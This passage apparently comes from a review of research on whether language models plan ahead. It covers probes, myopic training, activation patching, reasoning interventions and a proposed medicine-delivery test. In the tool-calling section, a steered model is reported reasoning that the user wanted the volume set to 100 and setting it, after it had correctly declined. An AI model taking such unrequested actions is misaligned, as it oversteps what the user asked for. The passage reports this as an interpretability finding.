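Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_θi ℓ_j

Wu and colleagues kept only the terms where j = i, so training did not reward computation in their "myopic" models that helps only later tokens.

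In an artificial task, the model had to output either the latest number in a series or, with some probability, the sum of sin(10x) over the ten numbers before it. Computing each sine as its number arrives makes the later sum easy but doesn't help with the current output. The ordinary model's error stayed below 0.1, while the myopic model's was about 1 or higher, close to the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero. This shows that transformers can learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it.

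Predicting ordinary text requires it much less, at least in small models. A GPT-2-sized model reached a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Wu and colleagues started those runs from models that had already trained normally, so part of the gap may reflect how much the myopic training had to undo. They also used passages of only 64 tokens, which leave little room for a plan that spans paragraphs.

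Pre-caching and planning overlap only partly. A model that stores a sine value for use at a later token is pre-caching but not planning. A model that represents "accountant" before writing "an" is planning, but myopic training would still reward it because the later word helps predict the next token.

### Traits of a response before its first word

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on activations at the end of a prompt to predict traits of the response that followed. The traits included its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the final choice in a multiple-choice question and whether that choice would be correct. The probes did better than chance on all of them, including on new datasets. They also predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

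Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but many of these traits depend heavily on the prompt. A hard maths problem usually needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detects difficulty could predict the number of steps even if the model had not worked out any of them.

On the story task, Hanna and Ameisen's patching test, described in the previous section, seldom produced the other prompt's animal. It changed the original animal at all in fewer than 30% of cases, though Llama-3-8B, the one model in both studies, responded more than the others. This is good evidence against a plan for the animal at the last token of the prompt, but the test didn't cover the other traits.

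Dong and colleagues also found that their probes were accurate at the start of a response, less accurate in the middle and accurate again near the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, focuses on local wording and then returns to the overall plan. But they trained these probes at the end of the prompt and applied them at later positions, so accuracy may have dipped partly because the model stores the same information differently in the middle of a response.

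Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover an entire paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break before it. They count a model as planning at a given scale if researchers can decode content of that scale before the model writes it. This is a much weaker standard than requiring the model to use that content to choose earlier words. One of their methods copies the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model continue. Another trains a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate model turns back into text.

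| Source of the text (Llama-3.2-3B) | Similarity to the real next paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the paragraph's first 5 tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| Original prompt and all earlier text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break therefore provide about as much information as seeing the next five tokens. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt, they could often recover the general subject but few details.

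They also ran an intervention test in which they asked a model for a paragraph on cleaning a house, followed by one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined activations from some layers of one run with activations from the remaining layers of the other, then had the model continue from the mixture in an empty prompt. Layers about 60–80% of the way through the network had the most influence on the topic. This shows where the topic is stored at the break between paragraphs, but not that the model relied on that stored information in the original runs, where it could have read the topic from the prompt.

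The timing suggests that the model does not prepare a paragraph far in advance, and Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that it plans only a relatively short way ahead. In Gemma-2-9B, text decoded just before the paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the coming topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses activations into a small set of codes instead of training probes. It then measures how much the codes from before a response reduce uncertainty about the codes from later in the response. In path-finding tasks, the earlier activations kept information about correct routes that the model did not output. We would expect this if the model considered several routes, but the prompt describes the whole graph, so the information might also come from a representation of the graph. The method doesn't change any activations,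 so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Block-stacking plans

A puzzle written as text can have a known best sequence of moves, which ordinary text lacks. In Blocksworld, a player moves coloured blocks one at a time to turn a starting arrangement into a goal. In *Unlocking the Future* (2024), Men, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to fill in the blocks in written plans of up to six steps. Each puzzle in the test set had only one shortest solution. The models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans correctly, and the researchers analysed 400 correct ones.

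A probe at the first step identified the block in the sixth step with 0.51 accuracy, compared with about 0.17 for random guessing among six colours. But the prompt contains the goal arrangement, and the final step must complete part of it, so a probe could rule out many colours even if the model had not planned the steps in between.

In an intervention test, Men and colleagues also hid the block names in all the earlier written steps, then revealed one step at a time. Revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They take this as causal proof of look-ahead, arguing that a greedy model, which considers only the next action, would not have stored anything useful for later. However, even a greedy model needs to know where the blocks are now, which depends on the moves already made. The experiment shows that later steps use earlier ones. Look-ahead would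 require earlier steps to depend on later ones, which they could test by changing what the last step has to be and checking whether the first step changes.

### Predictions that firm up as text accumulates

Whatever a probe finds at the start of a response, the model may later abandon. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that this happens because people write the prompt, and their text differs slightly from what the model itself would write. They describe the model's expectations about its whole response s, given the text so far I, as

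P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

At first, the prompt leaves many responses plausible, so the model relies on its general expectations, P(s). As the model adds its own text, I becomes more familiar and leaves fewer plausible responses, and the plan changes and then stabilizes.

In one test, two models wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, and regressions were used to predict later guesses from the models' activations, which is a form of probing. Predictions were much better for the next few numbers than for distant ones. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three guesses, the share of variance explained rose as the list grew, to nearly 0.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and almost 1 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

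This fits their account, but it is weak evidence of planning. The prompt asked for independent guesses, so the models didn't have to choose early guesses to prepare for later ones. The models also always chose the most likely token. If they fell into a repeating pattern, their later numbers would become easy to predict for the same reason as those in 0, 2, 4, 6. Each regression at the fixed distance was fit to only 69 lists, with thousands of activations as possible predictors, which makes a misleadingly good fit more likely.

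In their second experiment, Yan and colleagues changed the text instead of the activations. The models were given 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Llama continued a series of 64 numbers it had generated itself, the average was 9.4. This was the predicted effect, but with a true mean of −30 the bias became slightly worse, and Qwen showed no clear difference at any mean. The results show that a model's own text can change its predictions, but the general explanation needs more support.

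### Interventions on reasoning and on agents

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers separate steps to alter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single written step rarely affected the answer, and attributes this to repetition, since the model can recover what it needs from other steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer after each step. It often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Altering a later step will then have no effect, even if the model planned carefully beforehand.

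A model's decision may even come before any written reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether two models would call an external tool, such as a function that sets a device's volume. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering towards or away from a tool call changed 11–79% of decisions at the strongest setting, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. A steering direction from an unrelated task changed none. In one case, a model correctly declined to play a song, but when steered it reasoned that the user must want the volume set to 100, and set it.

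These results show that the direction controls the decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the steering throughout the prompt and the response, so it could have changed the decision directly at the end rather than through an early plan. Steering only until the reasoning begins would distinguish between these explanations.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, came closer to the chess design by patching activations between maths problems that differ in one operation. They gave Llama-3.3-70B the longer problem with a written solution that lacked the extra step but was complete for the shorter problem. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the solution's last token with those from the shorter problem and measured whether the model moved on to its final answer. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30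 to 0.88 at layer 36 of 80, where 1 means the model became as ready to answer as on the shorter problem.

In those layers, the model seems to compute whether any steps remain. This is useful for planning, but the patch might transfer only a decision to stop, not which operation is missing. A stronger test would use two problems that each lack a different operation and check whether the patched model writes the other problem's missing step. That would still test only the next step, not whether the first step depended on it.

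Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied models that act over many turns in a small maze and a simulated online shop. They probed for the value of each possible action, meaning how well things would go after it. In the maze, they based this value on the shortest route to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. In 34–58% of the maze decisions, the model chose a worse move although the probe ranked the best one first. In fewer than 2%, the model chose the best move although the probe ranked a worse one first. Like Leela's overridden solutions, these errors suggest that a model can represent which action leads to the best outcome and still choose another.

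Adding the probe's direction to the activations had limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues got better results by learning how activations normally change when the values of actions change, then adding that change. In the shop, a controller that combined the probe with this method raised the average reward of a 32-billion-parameter model from 0.358 to 0.452. This is evidence that something correlated with value can guide the model's choice. But for the maze, they learned the activation changes by comparing the same situation with a cell free and with it blocked, so the added change may partly represent the blocked cell itself. A value also sums up the future without specifying any later step, so a model could use it without having a plan.

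### An illustrative four-step test

None of these experiments changes information about a later written step and measures its effect on an earlier one, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess. The following invented example shows how an experiment might do so. The prompt asks for a plan to deliver medicine, with one step each for the tool to take, the path to follow, the obstacle to pass and the delivery:

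1. Only the west path reaches the clinic today.
2. The west path crosses a cliff.
3. The east path crosses a fallen tree.
4. The north path crosses a river.
5. Cliffs need a rope, fallen trees need a saw and rivers need a paddle.
6. The courier can carry one tool.

The right plan is to take the rope, follow the west path, climb the cliff and deliver the medicine. The altered prompt has "east" instead of "west" in line 1, which makes the saw the right tool. The model answers without reasoning first, and the experimenter records the probabilities of "rope", "saw" and "paddle" after "Step 1: take the".

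Line 1 corresponds to the chess square h6, because it determines whether the later step achieves anything. The words "cliff" and "fallen tree" correspond to h4. They are the same in both prompts, but by the middle layers their activations may also reflect whether each obstacle lies on the way to the clinic. The experimenter replaces the activations at these words with those from the altered prompt. If the model uses these activations to choose the tool, it should switch to the saw.

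The third tool is there to detect general damage. Here are two possible results, with made-up numbers:

| | Rope | Saw | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After patching, if the later step carries over | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| After patching, if the patch only does damage | 30% | 35% | 35% |

The log-odds of "rope" fall by about 3.0 in both cases, so the measure from the chess experiments would not distinguish them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested models that reason without writing and used the more informative score, which is how often swapping in an intermediate result from another prompt produced that prompt's answer. The rate was 90.1% at the start of the reasoning and 0.5% by the fifth unwritten step, so a patch applied too late can miss a result the model has already used.

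The order of the lines matters because information in a language model passes only from earlier text to later text. If line 1 came last, the activations at "cliff" would be identical in both prompts, so patching them would have no effect, however well the model planned.

A switch from the rope to the saw could still have other explanations. Ropes and cliffs often occur together in ordinary text, so the experimenter should pair tools with obstacles at random in each prompt. The patch might also transfer the name of the path rather than information about the obstacle. To check this, the experimenter could patch from a prompt that swaps "west" and "east" throughout, so that the cliff is still on the way to the clinic. If the patch transfers information about the obstacle, the model should still choose the rope.

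If patching has no effect, the model may still look ahead. It could work through the whole chain at the last position, where it has to name the tool, going from the clinic to the west path, then to the cliff and then to the rope. The transformer that finds paths through trees works much like this. To test for this, the experimenter would have to patch the last position layer by layer, using prompts that share one link of the chain and differ in the others.

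Even a clean switch to the saw would show only that the model looks ahead along one path, since it never has to compare plans. To test for planning, the experimenter could let all three paths reach the clinic and give each a travel time for the stretch after its obstacle. If the model is planning, changing one of those times should change the first tool whenever it changes which path is fastest. Patching the activations that carry the new time should have the same effect.

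The rest of the written plan adds little evidence of planning, because once the model has written "saw", that word and the prompt are enough to lead it to the east path. The experimenter can measure the word's influence by inserting "saw" as the first step of an otherwise unchanged run. If the model then takes the east path, it is following the text. If it takes the west path, it has probably kept its original route or worked it out again from line 1.

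The same approach could extend to the program that imports a library for a function forty lines later. The task description would determine which function the program needs, and tests would score the result. But several libraries can often do the same job, and a model may import a popular one by default. The experimenter would have to invent libraries that each support only one of the possible functions, which would make the experiment clearer but the programs less like those models usually write.
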